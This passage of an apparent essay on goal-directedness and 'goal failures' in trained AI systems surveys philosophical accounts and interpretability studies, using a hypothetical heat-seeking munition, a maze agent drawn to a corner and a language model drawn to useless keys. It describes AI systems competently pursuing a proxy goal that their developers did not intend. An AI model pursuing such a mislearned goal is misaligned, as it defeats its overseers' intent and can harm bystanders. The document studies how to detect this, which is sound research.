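- **At least two independent restoring forces.** Give the pendulum a steel bob and put a magnet beneath it. Gravity and magnetism now both pull it back.
- **Restoring forces that work in coordination.** This excludes the magnetic pendulum, but also the kidneys and muscles, since each responds separately to the blood.
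- **Restoring forces that are independent of the disturbing ones.** This excludes nearly every real case, because a goal-directed system works by matching its corrections to the disturbances.

Requiring a more complicated link between disturbance and correction does not help either. Bedau imagines a pendulum with a rubber band that warms and cools with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and concludes that the pendulum is still aimless.

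His own answer is that the pendulum lacks value, because its return to rest need not be good for anyone or anything. If an animal had a marble in a bowl as its organ of balance, the marble's return to the bottom would benefit the animal and so serve a goal, even though the marble would roll the same way as before. Someone's mere interest in the marble would not be enough, because the return must bring a real benefit.

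If directedness requires a benefit, as Bedau proposes, then the munition was not directed at the lorry, however skilfully it flew there, because hitting the lorry benefited nobody. Bedau objects to the simpler theory because it implies that a malfunctioning system would be "directed to the wrong goal", but this is what researchers who study goal failures want to describe. They need to separate the question of what a system is directed at from the question of whether reaching it is good, and his proposal combines the two.

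Researchers who keep the questions apart have to count the marble as directed after all. Nagel feared that the concept would then apply to almost everything and become superfluous. This would follow if directedness were all or nothing, but not if it has degrees. Every object has a temperature, yet ice and steam still differ in temperature. Similarly, the munition is more directed than the marble. The marble can recover from a push, but a ridge across the bowl will stop it, whereas the munition flies round a pylon and could follow a lorry that drives away.

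### Mistakes and markers

Biologists and philosophers have recently revived the idea that goals involve a standard. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg et al., 2025) argues that a goal-directed action is one that can go right or wrong, for example by happening too late or in the wrong place. This account doesn't refer to minds or intentions, and one of the paper's main examples is blood clotting.

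Clotting stops blood loss after an injury. The platelets that start it respond to a short, repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that injuries reliably expose to the blood. They have no way to detect the injury itself. Hill and colleagues call a trigger like this sequence a marker, and argue that mistakes and mimicry are possible in living things because different objects or events can have similar markers.

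In these terms, heat was the munition's marker for radar vehicles, and the lorry was hot too. This favours the sceptic's account of the strike, since we say that platelets respond to injury and sometimes make a mistake, not that they pursue collagen. But we say this because the animal needs to stop bleeding to survive, and the munition has no comparable need. Its developers need it to hit radar vehicles, and if their need sets the standard, the munition mistook the lorry for one. Without that standard, the munition's behaviour gives us no more reason to call heat the marker than to call it the target.

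### What if its actions had different effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a stricter test in *Discovering Agents*. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would set them differently if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it does not count as an agent.

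Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and slips the opposite way in the rest. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose that the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75% of the time. The two chances change places, so a mouse that has learned about the ice from repeated trials should choose left in order to end up on the right. If it does, it is adapting to the effects of its choice. A marble would roll to the bottom of its bowl whatever followed from its being there, so this test excludes the marble.

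Kenton and colleagues' test for agency is whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects, so a trained network can pass or fail depending on whether the effects change before or after training. They give the example of a thermostat attached to a heater that somebody has altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat behaves as before and makes the room colder, so it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the alteration, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reward. The training process would produce a different network if actions had different effects, but the finished network, with its weights frozen, generally would not adapt.

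Suppose a mechanic reverses the munition's steering, so that a command to turn left turns it right. Every correction now adds to the error, and with *k* at 0.5, an error of 10 degrees grows to 15 and then 22.5. With its network frozen, the munition flies away from the lorry and fails the test. If the developers reversed the steering in the simulator and retrained the network, it would learn the new commands, so the munition together with its training passes.

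However, passing in this way does not show that the munition pursues heat. Training adapts the network to whatever earns the reward. On the original simulated flights, hitting hot objects earned the same reward as hitting radar vehicles. If the developers had added radar vehicles with cold generators, training would have produced a munition that hit those too. The test applied to training therefore identifies the reward as the goal, and the reward was correct. The wrong goal, if there is one, belongs to the frozen network, which does not count as an agent.

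Many goal failures may be like this, since most of the trained agents in this research had fixed weights during testing. But a system with fixed weights can sometimes still change its behaviour. A network with memory could detect during a flight that its turns were going the wrong way, and a language model could read that someone had swapped the controls. Such systems could pass the test while in use.

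The result also depends on what the modeller includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. They analyse an actor-critic system, like the CoinRun agent. A detailed diagram of the system shows two agents, an actor whose goal is a high score from the critic and a critic whose goal is accurate prediction. A coarser diagram shows only one agent.

### A score for pursuit

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. Like Dennett, they treat a goal as something that helps to predict behaviour. Their method has four steps:

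1. Choose which of the system's outputs to treat as decisions, and a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a value.
2. For every level of success that a system could have at obtaining this utility, find the most random behaviour that achieves it.
3. Out of all these behaviours, pick the one that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a prediction that treats every option as equally likely.

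Including every level of success lets a clumsy system still count as pursuing something. Using the most random behaviour at each level avoids further assumptions about how the system chooses.

With two options, the calculation is short. Let *q* be the share of choices in which the system takes the option with the higher utility. The best prediction then gives that option a probability of *q*, and the score is

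ln 2 + *q* ln *q* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*).

The score is in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. For *q* = 0.95, the last two terms are −0.049 and −0.150, so the score is 0.693 − 0.199, or about 0.49.

| Share of choices for the favoured option | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 5% | 0.49 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The score measures how much evidence each choice gives that the system is not choosing at random. At 0.49 nats per choice, ten choices would typically shift the odds against randomness by a factor of about 140.

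In the bottom rows of the table, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always runs to it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this result and defend it, arguing that the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident. They add that anyone who prefers a negative score for avoidance can multiply the score by −1 whenever the system does worse than chance.

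That sign is essential for the munition. In the trials where it hit a hot lorry 95% of the time and a cool radar vehicle 5% of the time, the munition scores 0.49 without the sign for pursuing lorries and also 0.49 for pursuing radar vehicles. With the sign, the radar-vehicle score is −0.49.

The measure becomes more informative when the scenes vary. Suppose the lorry is hot in half the trials and the radar vehicle is hot in the other half, and the munition hits the hot object 95% of the time in each half. It then hits lorries half the time and radar vehicles half the time, so it scores 0 for pursuing either one but still scores 0.49 for pursuing hot objects. In cloud, where its turns are unrelated to any object, all three scores would be about 0 over many flights.

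The score has limits that affect how far a tester can rely on it:

- **It depends on the conditions.** In the original simulator, the hot object was always the radar vehicle, so the scores for heat and for radar vehicles would have been identical. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal may be one that goes on predicting behaviour after a distribution shift, but they leave this to later work.
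- **It depends on the outcomes that the tester thinks to measure.** If nobody records temperature, the munition's score in the varied scenes is 0. At the other extreme, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a perfect score for pursuing its own actions, so the tester has to leave those out.
- **It is lower for easy goals.** In a small simulated world with a cliff and a gusty wind, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the region that counted as the goal. The score of an optimal agent for reaching that region fell, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. A munition that hits a hot vehicle in a crowded car park similarly gives little evidence of what it is after.

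Like the earlier behavioural tests, the score cannot distinguish a munition that pursues hot objects from one that consistently mistakes them for radar vehicles.

### A marble, a munition and a courier

Which systems qualify depends on the test. The table applies three of the tests to systems discussed above and gives the most plausible result for each.

| System | Persistent and plastic? | Adapts in use if its actions have new effects? | Benefits someone? |
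|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Munition near a hot lorry | Yes | No | No |
| Munition in cloud | No | No | No |
| Courier driving to the wrong address | Yes | Yes | No |

The courier is the clearest case of a goal failure. He takes a detour when a road is closed, and if his steering were reversed, he would soon notice and adjust. The munition near the lorry can also find a way around an obstacle, but it could not adjust to reversed steering. Someone applying the stricter test, which requires both abilities, could say that the munition has no goal in the full sense and that the lorry strike only resembles what the courier does.

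The munition gets the same three answers as the marble, so yes-or-no tests cannot explain why only the munition is dangerous. The two objects differ in how much they can overcome. The marble recovers only from pushes that leave it inside the bowl, while the munition reaches hot objects from any direction, across kilometres of open country and past obstacles it has never encountered.

Competent pursuit of a wrong outcome is therefore a cluster of properties, and the main ones come in degrees. No natural point on the scale separates a tendency from a goal, so anyone who needs a threshold has to choose one. That choice does not affect the measurements. Two testers who agree on the outcome, the gusts, the obstacles and the starting positions should get about the same figures for the same munition, even if one calls the result a goal and the other calls it a reflex.

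## By whose standard is the outcome wrong?

The testers who disagree about the word "goal" would still agree that the munition should not have hit the lorry. Their measurements can't establish this, because a munition built to hit lorries could produce the same figures. The munition's goal is wrong only if somebody wanted it to do something else. An argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke implies that mechanical faults depend on people's intentions in a similar way, since even a jammed fin counts as broken only relative to a plan for the machine. If so, a critic can't treat this dependence as a special weakness of goal failure.

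### The stuck gear

Kripke asked what makes it true that a physical machine is running one program and not another. He used the question to argue against functionalism, which in its best-known form compares the mind to a program running on the brain. He sketched the argument in a footnote to *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) and developed it in lectures two years later. Burgess's *Kripke on Functionalism* (2016) sets out the later version from a transcript.

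If a calculator has only ever handled numbers below 57, answers that all fit addition also fit "quus", Kripke's name for a function that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Suppose someone now enters 68 + 57, a gear sticks, and the calculator shows 5. The stuck gear is a fault if the calculator's job is to add, but it has produced the right answer if the job is to compute quus. *Kripke contra computationalism* (Feser, 2012) points out that, in the quus case, a gear that didn't stick could count as the malfunction.

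Saying that the calculator would have shown 125 if nothing had gone wrong doesn't help, because it already assumes that the calculator's job is to add. Jeff Buechner's chapter *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011) describes the circularity: we can tell which function a machine computes only by setting aside its breakdowns, which we can identify only if we already know the function. Burgess considers this the crucial point. "Is malfunctioning" is not a physical property of an object, although "is malfunctioning if considered as an implementation of program T" may be one. We rarely notice the missing qualification because machines usually have designers whose intentions supply it, but a machine that fell from the sky would have no designer.

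An engineer could trace the calculator's gears to work out what it will do with any pair of numbers. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* argues that the standard account of what it takes for a physical system to compute a function escapes Kripke's criticism without becoming circular. But even if engineers can establish what a machine computes, they still need to know what it should compute. The munition's developers have every weight in its network and could calculate its response to any image, but the result would not make the lorry a wrong target.

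The same is true of the cloud miss. Suppose the developers had wanted the munition to ditch in an empty field whenever its camera cannot see, as a safety feature. The flight that veered out of the cloud and into a field would then have gone as planned. Its turns bore no relation to any object on the ground, whatever anyone wanted, but that is a defect only by some standard. Capability failure therefore depends on an observer's standard as much as goal failure does. A critic who rejects goal failures because people have to supply the standard must also reject capability failures such as jammed fins. The critic can still argue that the munition isn't directed at anything, but that is an objection to "goal", not to "failure".

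A malfunction can be real even if it depends on a designer. Baker, in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, argues that the standards that apply to artefacts are part of reality and not just "in our concepts". On her view, being a telephone is a real property, distinct from our concept of a telephone.

Burgess also considers whether nature itself could supply the standard. Some followers of the philosopher David Lewis hold that certain distinctions are more natural than others, and that a machine or a mind counts as following the rule that fits those distinctions. Burgess does not find this credible. It also has the awkward implication that the munition was probably right to hit the lorry, because temperature is a basic physical quantity, while "radar vehicle" groups objects by what people use them for.

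### What the developers and the commander wanted

The most familiar standard is what somebody intended. The developers wanted a munition that hits radar vehicles, so by that standard the lorry strike and the cloud miss were both failures.

A commander may want something different from what the developers wanted. If the commander orders an attack on one radar vehicle and the munition hits another a kilometre away, it has done what the developers built it to do but not what the commander ordered. A commander who has heard about the problem with heat might also launch the munition at a column of military lorries. If it hits one, it has done what the commander wanted because of a tendency that the developers would call a fault.

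If the lorries' engines are cold and it misses them all, the commander may complain that it malfunctioned. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, would disagree. They give the example of a telephone used as a doorstop. If the door swings shut, the telephone is not a defective doorstop, because it isn't a doorstop. They hold that an object malfunctions only in a use that its designer intended or that is commonly accepted.

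Intentions also leave some cases open. Suppose the munition hits a lorry carrying a civilian weather radar, which the developers never considered. If an investigator asks whether they meant "radar vehicle" to include it, they may have to decide on the spot. Kripke's problem applies to people too. They can say what they meant by a word, but it is hard to say what made that their meaning for cases they had never thought about. This matters little for an ordinary lorry, which none of the developers would have accepted as a target.

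### What the developers wrote down

A written standard is useful because other people can check it. The munition's training objective, *R*<sub>radar</sub>, gives the lorry strike a 0, but it also gives the cloud miss a 0 and would give a hit on a crowded bus a 0. It therefore rates wasting a munition and killing a busload of people as equally bad.

The developers could add penalties for lorries, buses and ambulances, but they would never finish the list. Floridi and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with a film camera that overheats and may burn its user. They argue that a definition of the camera's function that also ruled out burning anyone, interfering with other appliances, producing smoke or foul smells, and so on would never be complete. They prefer to say that the function is to take pictures, and that not burning people is a constraint on how the camera should do so. A written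 objective for a weapon likewise depends on constraints that nobody has written down.

The formula also has to apply outside the simulator. Suppose the simulator detects a hit on a radar vehicle by checking a label on each simulated object. Real lorries and radar vehicles carry no such labels, so *R*<sub>radar</sub> has no value for a real strike until somebody decides which real objects correspond to which labels, which will require asking what the developers intended.

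The formula can be mistaken too. If the developers had typed *R*<sub>hot</sub> by accident, the lorry strike would have scored 1, but they would still have called it a failure, because they would have judged the formula by what they wanted. A written objective is good evidence of what somebody intended and can settle disputes about it, but there seems little reason to follow the objective once people know that it misstates the intention.

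### What training selected

Nobody chose a network's weights, so a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's intention would be useful. Biologists and philosophers have needed such a standard for organs. In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. A heart that cannot pump is therefore defective, even though no one designed it.

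Wright's proposal counts some effects as functions when they are not. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) cites a well-known counterexample, in which a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, even though poisoning people is not the leak's function. Other theories, including Ruth Millikan's influential 1984 theory, require a more specific history, in which earlier things of the same kind were reproduced because of what they did. Natural selection is the main example of such a history.

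Butlin argues that training can play the same role. He finds five elements in both processes:

- something with features that can persist or change, such as a population or a network;
- an environment;
- inputs from that environment;
- outputs that affect it;
- feedback that determines which features persist.

Training keeps the combinations of weights that have the right effects and alters the others, so a feature of the network can have the function of producing whatever effect caused it to persist. Butlin acknowledges that the analogy with natural selection is imperfect, since selection changes a population over generations while training changes a single system. But both can build up complex adaptations and enable systems to bring about results reliably.

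Training also helps with a standard objection to theories that base function on selection. *Rethinking Biological Functions* notes that these theories have trouble with a newly invented gadget, which can have an obvious function although nothing has selected it yet. A trained network, however, has been through millions of rounds of adjustment before anyone uses it.

Butlin distinguishes having functions from having a goal. AlexNet, an image classifier, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by comparing its answers with the correct labels. Its features have functions, but Butlin denies that it has a goal, because its answers did not affect which picture came next and it could not learn to give one answer in order to improve the result of a later one. Reinforcement learning allows a system to learn outputs for their later effects. For example, one of the munition's early turns brings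 no reward itself, but training can strengthen it because it makes a later hit possible. On Butlin's account, a system has a goal if its outputs result from this kind of learning.

The munition therefore has a goal, and keeps it after its developers freeze the weights, because its turns still result from that learning. Kenton and colleagues' test gave the opposite result for the frozen network because they ask what the system would do now if its actions had different effects, while Butlin asks how it came to act as it does.

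This reliance on history means that two systems can behave alike even though only one has a goal. Suppose a contractor records the munition's camera images and steering commands, and trains a second network to reproduce the commands from the images by the method used for AlexNet. The imitation flies into the same lorry by the same route. Butlin holds that imitations of this kind are not agents, so the original has a goal and the copy has none. Nor has the copy failed by the standard of its own training, which favoured matching the original's commands. This may be a reasonable way to use the word "goal", but it would be a poor guide to which munition to keep away from a road, because both hit the lorry.

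### The frog and the pellet

Even if training gives the munition a function, we still have to work out which one. Fodor's frog raises the same problem. If an experimenter flicks a pellet past it, the frog snaps at the pellet, and has either failed to catch a fly or succeeded in catching a small dark thing. Feser reports Buechner's more general claim that for any program natural selection might have given us, some other program would have had the same survival value.

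Karen Neander (1995) proposed that when we say what evolution selected a part to do, we should choose the "lowest level of description" that applies (quoted in Floridi and colleagues). The part malfunctions when it cannot do what we have described. The frog's detector responds to small dark moving things, which helps the frog catch flies and so stay alive to breed. Selection favoured all of these effects, but responding to small dark moving things is the detector's own immediate contribution. On this view, the detector works properly when the frog snaps at a pellet, and would malfunction if it made the frog snap at a snail. For Millikan, what matters is what the rest of the frog needs from the detector's signal. A pellet does not nourish the frog, so the signal is for food and the pellet is a mistake.

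The two theories also disagree about the munition. Its network steered toward heat, which led it to hit radar vehicles and earn reward. If its function is described at the lowest level, that function is to steer toward heat, and the lorry strike was not a malfunction. If its function depends on why the steering earned reward, that function was to reach radar vehicles, and the network misidentified the lorry as one. The first answer resembles the view that the munition competently pursued heat, while the second is the sceptic's account of the strike. We therefore have to choose between the two theories before either can settle that dispute.

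The target and its proxy coincided on every simulated flight, as the coin and the end of the level did in CoinRun. The training record therefore cannot show whether the weights persisted because they led to radar vehicles or because they led to heat, so it gives no basis for the choice.

A defender of selection could point out that the simulation software contained *R*<sub>radar</sub>, so the munition earned its reward because the object was a radar vehicle, and would not have earned it for a hot lorry. This is a real difference from the team that used *R*<sub>hot</sub>, even though both teams ended up with identical weights. But the defender has settled the question by reading the developers' formula, so the standard no longer comes from selection alone. If the formula contains a typing error, the network's function will contain it too.

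### A network that runs exactly as trained

No part was broken in the lorry strike. The camera worked, the processor carried out every multiplication correctly, and the fins moved as commanded. Floridi and colleagues ask whether software can malfunction in such cases or can only be badly designed.

They define two ways in which an artefact can malfunction. It has a dysfunction if it does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect from things of its type, like a car's starter motor with missing teeth. It has a misfunction if it can do its job but also causes some harm that a normal example would not, like the overheating camera. A single bad result is not enough to count as a malfunction. An anti-aircraft missile can work properly and still miss, but one that cannot hit its target is defective.

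All copies of a program contain the same instructions, so on the same hardware no copy can do worse than the others. Floridi and colleagues imagine a programmer who wants to multiply *x* and *y* but accidentally writes *x* + *y*, so every copy adds correctly. They also describe a 2008 update to the online game *EVE Online* that left several thousand computers unable to start because one of its files had the same name as a file Windows needed to start up. No copy of the update was defective compared with the rest. They blame the design in both cases, but allow that a whole type of software can misfunction in a loose sense if a comparable type could do the same job without the harm.

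They trace an artefact through the stages of its production to find where an error entered. The table shows this for their example program, which calculates factorials (such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and for the munition.

| Stage | Factorial program | Munition |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Obtain the factorial of an integer | Hit radar vehicles |
| Function | From integers to integers | From camera images to steering commands |
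| Method | Multiply the number by the factorial of the number below it | No written method; a reward formula and a simulator |
| Program | Instructions in the language C | Weights found by training |
| Hardware | Enough memory | Camera, processor and fins |

The specification and reward formula matched the developers' intent, and the hardware worked. The error came from the simulator, where all the generators were hot. Under Floridi and colleagues' definitions, no individual munition malfunctioned, because every copy would have flown into the same lorry. The munition type misfunctions in their loose sense, because the developers could have trained a comparable network with some cold generators that would have avoided the lorry.

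The cloud miss was not a dysfunction either, if no munition of this type can see through cloud. Whether a machine is broken or badly designed is therefore a separate question from whether it has a capability failure or a goal failure. A jammed fin on one bomb is a capability failure in a broken machine, while the cloud miss is one that comes from the design. The lorry strike is a goal failure that comes from the design, but a broken machine can have a goal failure too. If a faulty memory chip changed one digit of a JDAM's coordinates after the crew had entered them correctly, the bomb would fly accurately to the wrong place.

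This affects what an armed force should do after an accident. It can repair the bomb with the faulty chip and go on using the others. After the lorry strike, inspecting that munition's hardware would reveal no fault, and a replacement copy would behave the same way. Floridi and colleagues draw the same contrast for cameras, where the maker has to recall a whole model if every unit overheats.

In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) dispute this conclusion. They argue that blaming every failure on either the hardware or a design error presupposes what they call "complete control" by the software's creators. That view treats a program as self-contained and assumes that the program determines how the machine will behave, which they consider untenable for modern software and computers. They add that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why it failed and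 who, if anyone, could have anticipated it.

Their objection is even more plausible for a trained network. The programmer who wrote *x* + *y* typed the wrong symbol, and a colleague could have found the mistake by reading the code. None of the munition's developers wrote an instruction to fly at hot objects. One wrote a correct reward formula, another gave the simulated vehicles realistic generators, and a third approved a network that hit its target nearly every time. The strike did result from a flaw in the design, but an investigator could read every line the developers wrote without finding the tendency that caused it.

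## What has been found when trained networks were examined for goals?

An investigator has to look inside the trained network to find what makes the munition tend to fly at hot objects. Researchers have searched several real networks for goals this way. Others have checked whether a system's errors cluster or scatter, or have changed its instructions to see whether an apparent goal disappears.

### The cheese and the corner

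*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide an agent through mazes. During training, the agent earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which always lay in the top-right part of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner instead.

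Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split, so the agent had to choose. Using three distances, including the one from the cheese to the corner, they predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was closer in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. They conclude that the network has several goals, and that the maze affects which one it pursues.

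The researchers then looked at the network's activations, the numbers its units produce while processing an image. Unlike the weights, activations change with every image. About halfway through, the network has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids, or channels, of 16 by 16. The researchers inspected pictures of these channels and found 11 whose high values tracked the cheese's position in the maze.

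To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced their values with ones recorded in a different maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the split in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the location of the cheese, but they also carry other information.

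The researchers could redirect the agent by setting a single activation to a high value. The agent then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels did, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

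People can read these channels and change them to send the system elsewhere, as they can with the target coordinates in a JDAM. It is less clear that the channels contain a goal, because they may only record where the cheese is. In that case, changing them would mislead the network about the cheese's location without changing what it is trying to do. Mini and colleagues report a result that fits this reading. When they subtracted the difference between the activations with and without cheese, it often had the same effect as preventing the network from seeing the cheese.

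The 11 channels also track the goal that the developers intended. The evidence about the wrong goal, reaching the corner, is weaker. The researchers built a similar set of numbers from two versions of a maze, one with a higher top-right corner. Adding these numbers made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting them did not make it less likely. If the numbers simply measured the network's tendency to go to the corner, subtracting them should have reduced that tendency.

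The same method could help with the lorry strike. Engineers could look for activations in the munition's network that track the presence of radar vehicles, whether hot or cold. If they found some, and the munition still flew at the hot lorry, the network could tell a radar vehicle from a lorry but was not using that ability to choose its target. If they found none, the sceptic's explanation would be harder to reject, though the engineers might have missed them.

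### Reading goals with a probe

Mini and colleagues knew that they were looking for cheese. A more ambitious method would detect whether a network has a goal at all, without a guess about what it is. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to do this by comparing two ways of generating a policy. One is to choose its actions at random. The other is to choose a reward function at random and then find a policy that is nearly optimal for it. Their score for a policy π is

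*G*(π) = *P*(π | reward chosen first) / *P*(π | actions chosen at random).

If both methods are equally likely to have been used, the score is *p* / (1 − *p*) by Bayes' rule, where *p* is the probability that the policy came from a reward. Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate *p*. An estimate of 0.9 gives a score of 9. In a stricter version, only a few situations carry any reward, so a good policy has to plan further ahead.

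The first test of the classifier used 10,000 small artificial worlds, each with ten situations and four actions. The most useful clue was whether the policy ever chose to stay where it was, followed by how many other situations it could reach. Policies that the classifier rated as goal-directed tended to keep moving and to keep many situations within reach. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it would give a low score to anything that pursues a goal by waiting, such as a cat at a mousehole.

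In an experiment on language models, researchers varied the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that received feedback, which was easier to vary than rewards. They trained copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, giving some copies feedback on every token in the text and others on only one random token. A classifier learned to use the copies' activations to tell the two kinds apart. It still ranked them correctly on a different set of problems, and it placed copies with feedback on ten tokens between the two kinds.

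Xu and Rivera call these results preliminary. The classifier detected how sparse the feedback had been for copies that were all learning to do mathematics. They assume that sparse feedback indicates goal-directedness because it did under their definition for small worlds. Even a perfect version of this test would not distinguish a munition that pursues radar vehicles from one that pursues heat, since both rewards are equally sparse.

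Rajcic and Søgaard replied with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained a probe, a second program, to predict which task a network had learned from its weights, the numbers inside it. Both a simple probe and a more flexible one did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in networks, because many different sets of weights can achieve the same goal.

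A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by a second. The pairs (2, 3), (6, 1) and (−2, −3) all multiply the input by 6, while (2, −3) and (−2, 3) multiply it by −6. A probe that only takes a weighted sum of the two numbers cannot separate the first group from the second, because the difference depends on both weights together. An engineer can separate them by multiplying the weights, or by giving the network an input and looking at the output.

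There are several reasons to doubt that the result extends to larger systems:

- The probe read raw weights, whereas Mini and colleagues and Xu and Rivera looked at activations, which show what the network does with a particular input.
- Xu and Rivera compared copies of one language model, in which the same unit is likely to do much the same job. Separately trained networks need not match in this way.
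- The small networks only sorted data points. On Butlin's account they have functions but no goals, so a failure to find goals in them is weak evidence about systems that act.
- Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the limits of their probes may explain the failure.

Their experiment is good evidence against expecting a universal probe that can identify any network's goal from its weights. It does not rule out learning something about a network's goals by studying that network closely, as Mini and colleagues did.

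### A language model's map

Arghal and colleagues used both behavioural tests and probes to study GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that kept moving toward useless keys. They gave the model grids written as text, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and told it to reach a goal square. Its moves were optimal less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls.

They also reflected or rotated the grids, swapped rows with columns, or exchanged the start and the goal, all of which left the task equally hard. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. This rules out a simple habit such as the CoinRun agent's tendency to run right, which would have failed once the grid was reflected.

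Another test gave the model two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key. The researchers suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal does not always suppress this association.

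They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it started to reason. On 11-by-11 grids, a probe limited to weighted sums of the activations identified 39.1% of squares correctly, and a more flexible one identified 75.7%. The better probe nearly always labelled the goal square as a goal, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as goals too. Its estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids. Walls were much less clear than goals in the reconstructions.

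Arghal and colleagues used the blurred map they had decoded to try to separate errors caused by false beliefs from errors caused by a lack of direction. At each step, they worked out the best moves on the real grid and the best moves if the decoded map were accurate. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, though the figure fell to 37.4% on the most maze-like grids. They infer that many of the errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a failure to pursue the goal.

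If that is right, those errors are capability failures, and testers can use the method to check the kind of explanation the sceptic offers for the lorry strike. However, an inaccurate map will also make some wrong moves look right by luck, because there are only four directions and two of them are often equally good. In nearly every condition, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded map, so the model must have had some information that the map lacked.

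It is also uncertain whether the model uses the information the probes decoded. The researchers replaced some of its activations with ones from a grid where the model or the goal was in another position. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or immediately before the model's answer. Changing one layer at the places where the probes had found the map had no effect. In the maze network, by contrast, editing one number often changed the moves. Decoding a goal's location therefore does not show that the location drives behaviour, and engineers would need to test a weapon both for whether the location can be decoded and for whether it drives behaviour.

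After the model reasoned, the map was harder to decode from its activations, with accuracy falling from about 75% to 60%, but its next move was easier to predict, with accuracy rising from 41.5% to 66.5%. Before the model reasoned, a probe could predict its next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% by chance. The model seems to have some information about its route in advance, but not a detailed plan that can be decoded.

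Arghal and colleagues gave the model an explicit objective in its instructions. They noticed its unexpected attraction to keys in its behaviour, and the probes for the map did not look for keys. Langosco and colleagues had seen the maze agent run to the corner before anyone examined its activations. In these studies, looking inside a network helped to explain a wrong goal that researchers already suspected, but it did not reveal a new one.

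### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Another approach is to repeat the same task many times and compare the errors. A system that competently pursues the wrong outcome should keep ending up in the same wrong place, while the errors of one that is merely confused should scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting error into two parts:

error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance.

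Bias is the distance between the average result and the target. Variance measures how much the results differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance (variance / error). It is 0 if every attempt goes wrong in the same way and 1 if the errors have no consistent direction.

Suppose four bombs land 9, 10, 10 and 11 metres east of their target. The average miss is 10 metres, so bias<sup>2</sup> is 100. The variance is 0.5, and the error-incoherence is 0.5 / 100.5, or about 0.005. If two bombs land 10 metres east and two land 10 metres west, the average miss is 0, the variance is 100 and the error-incoherence is 1.

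For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues use a version for probabilities. Let *y* be the correct answer, *f* the probabilities that the model gives in one attempt and *f̄* their average over many attempts, calculated from logarithms. Then

error = *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*y* ‖ *f̄*) + average of *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*f̄* ‖ *f*),

where *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The first term plays the part of bias<sup>2</sup> and the second is the variance. If a question has two options and a model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 in one attempt and 0.1 in the next, the terms are 0.69 and 0.51, and the error-incoherence is 0.42. If the model gives it 0.1 both times, the error-incoherence is 0.

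They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software and questions about the model's own attitudes to safety. They usually collected at least 30 attempts per question and grouped questions by how long the models reasoned about them. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

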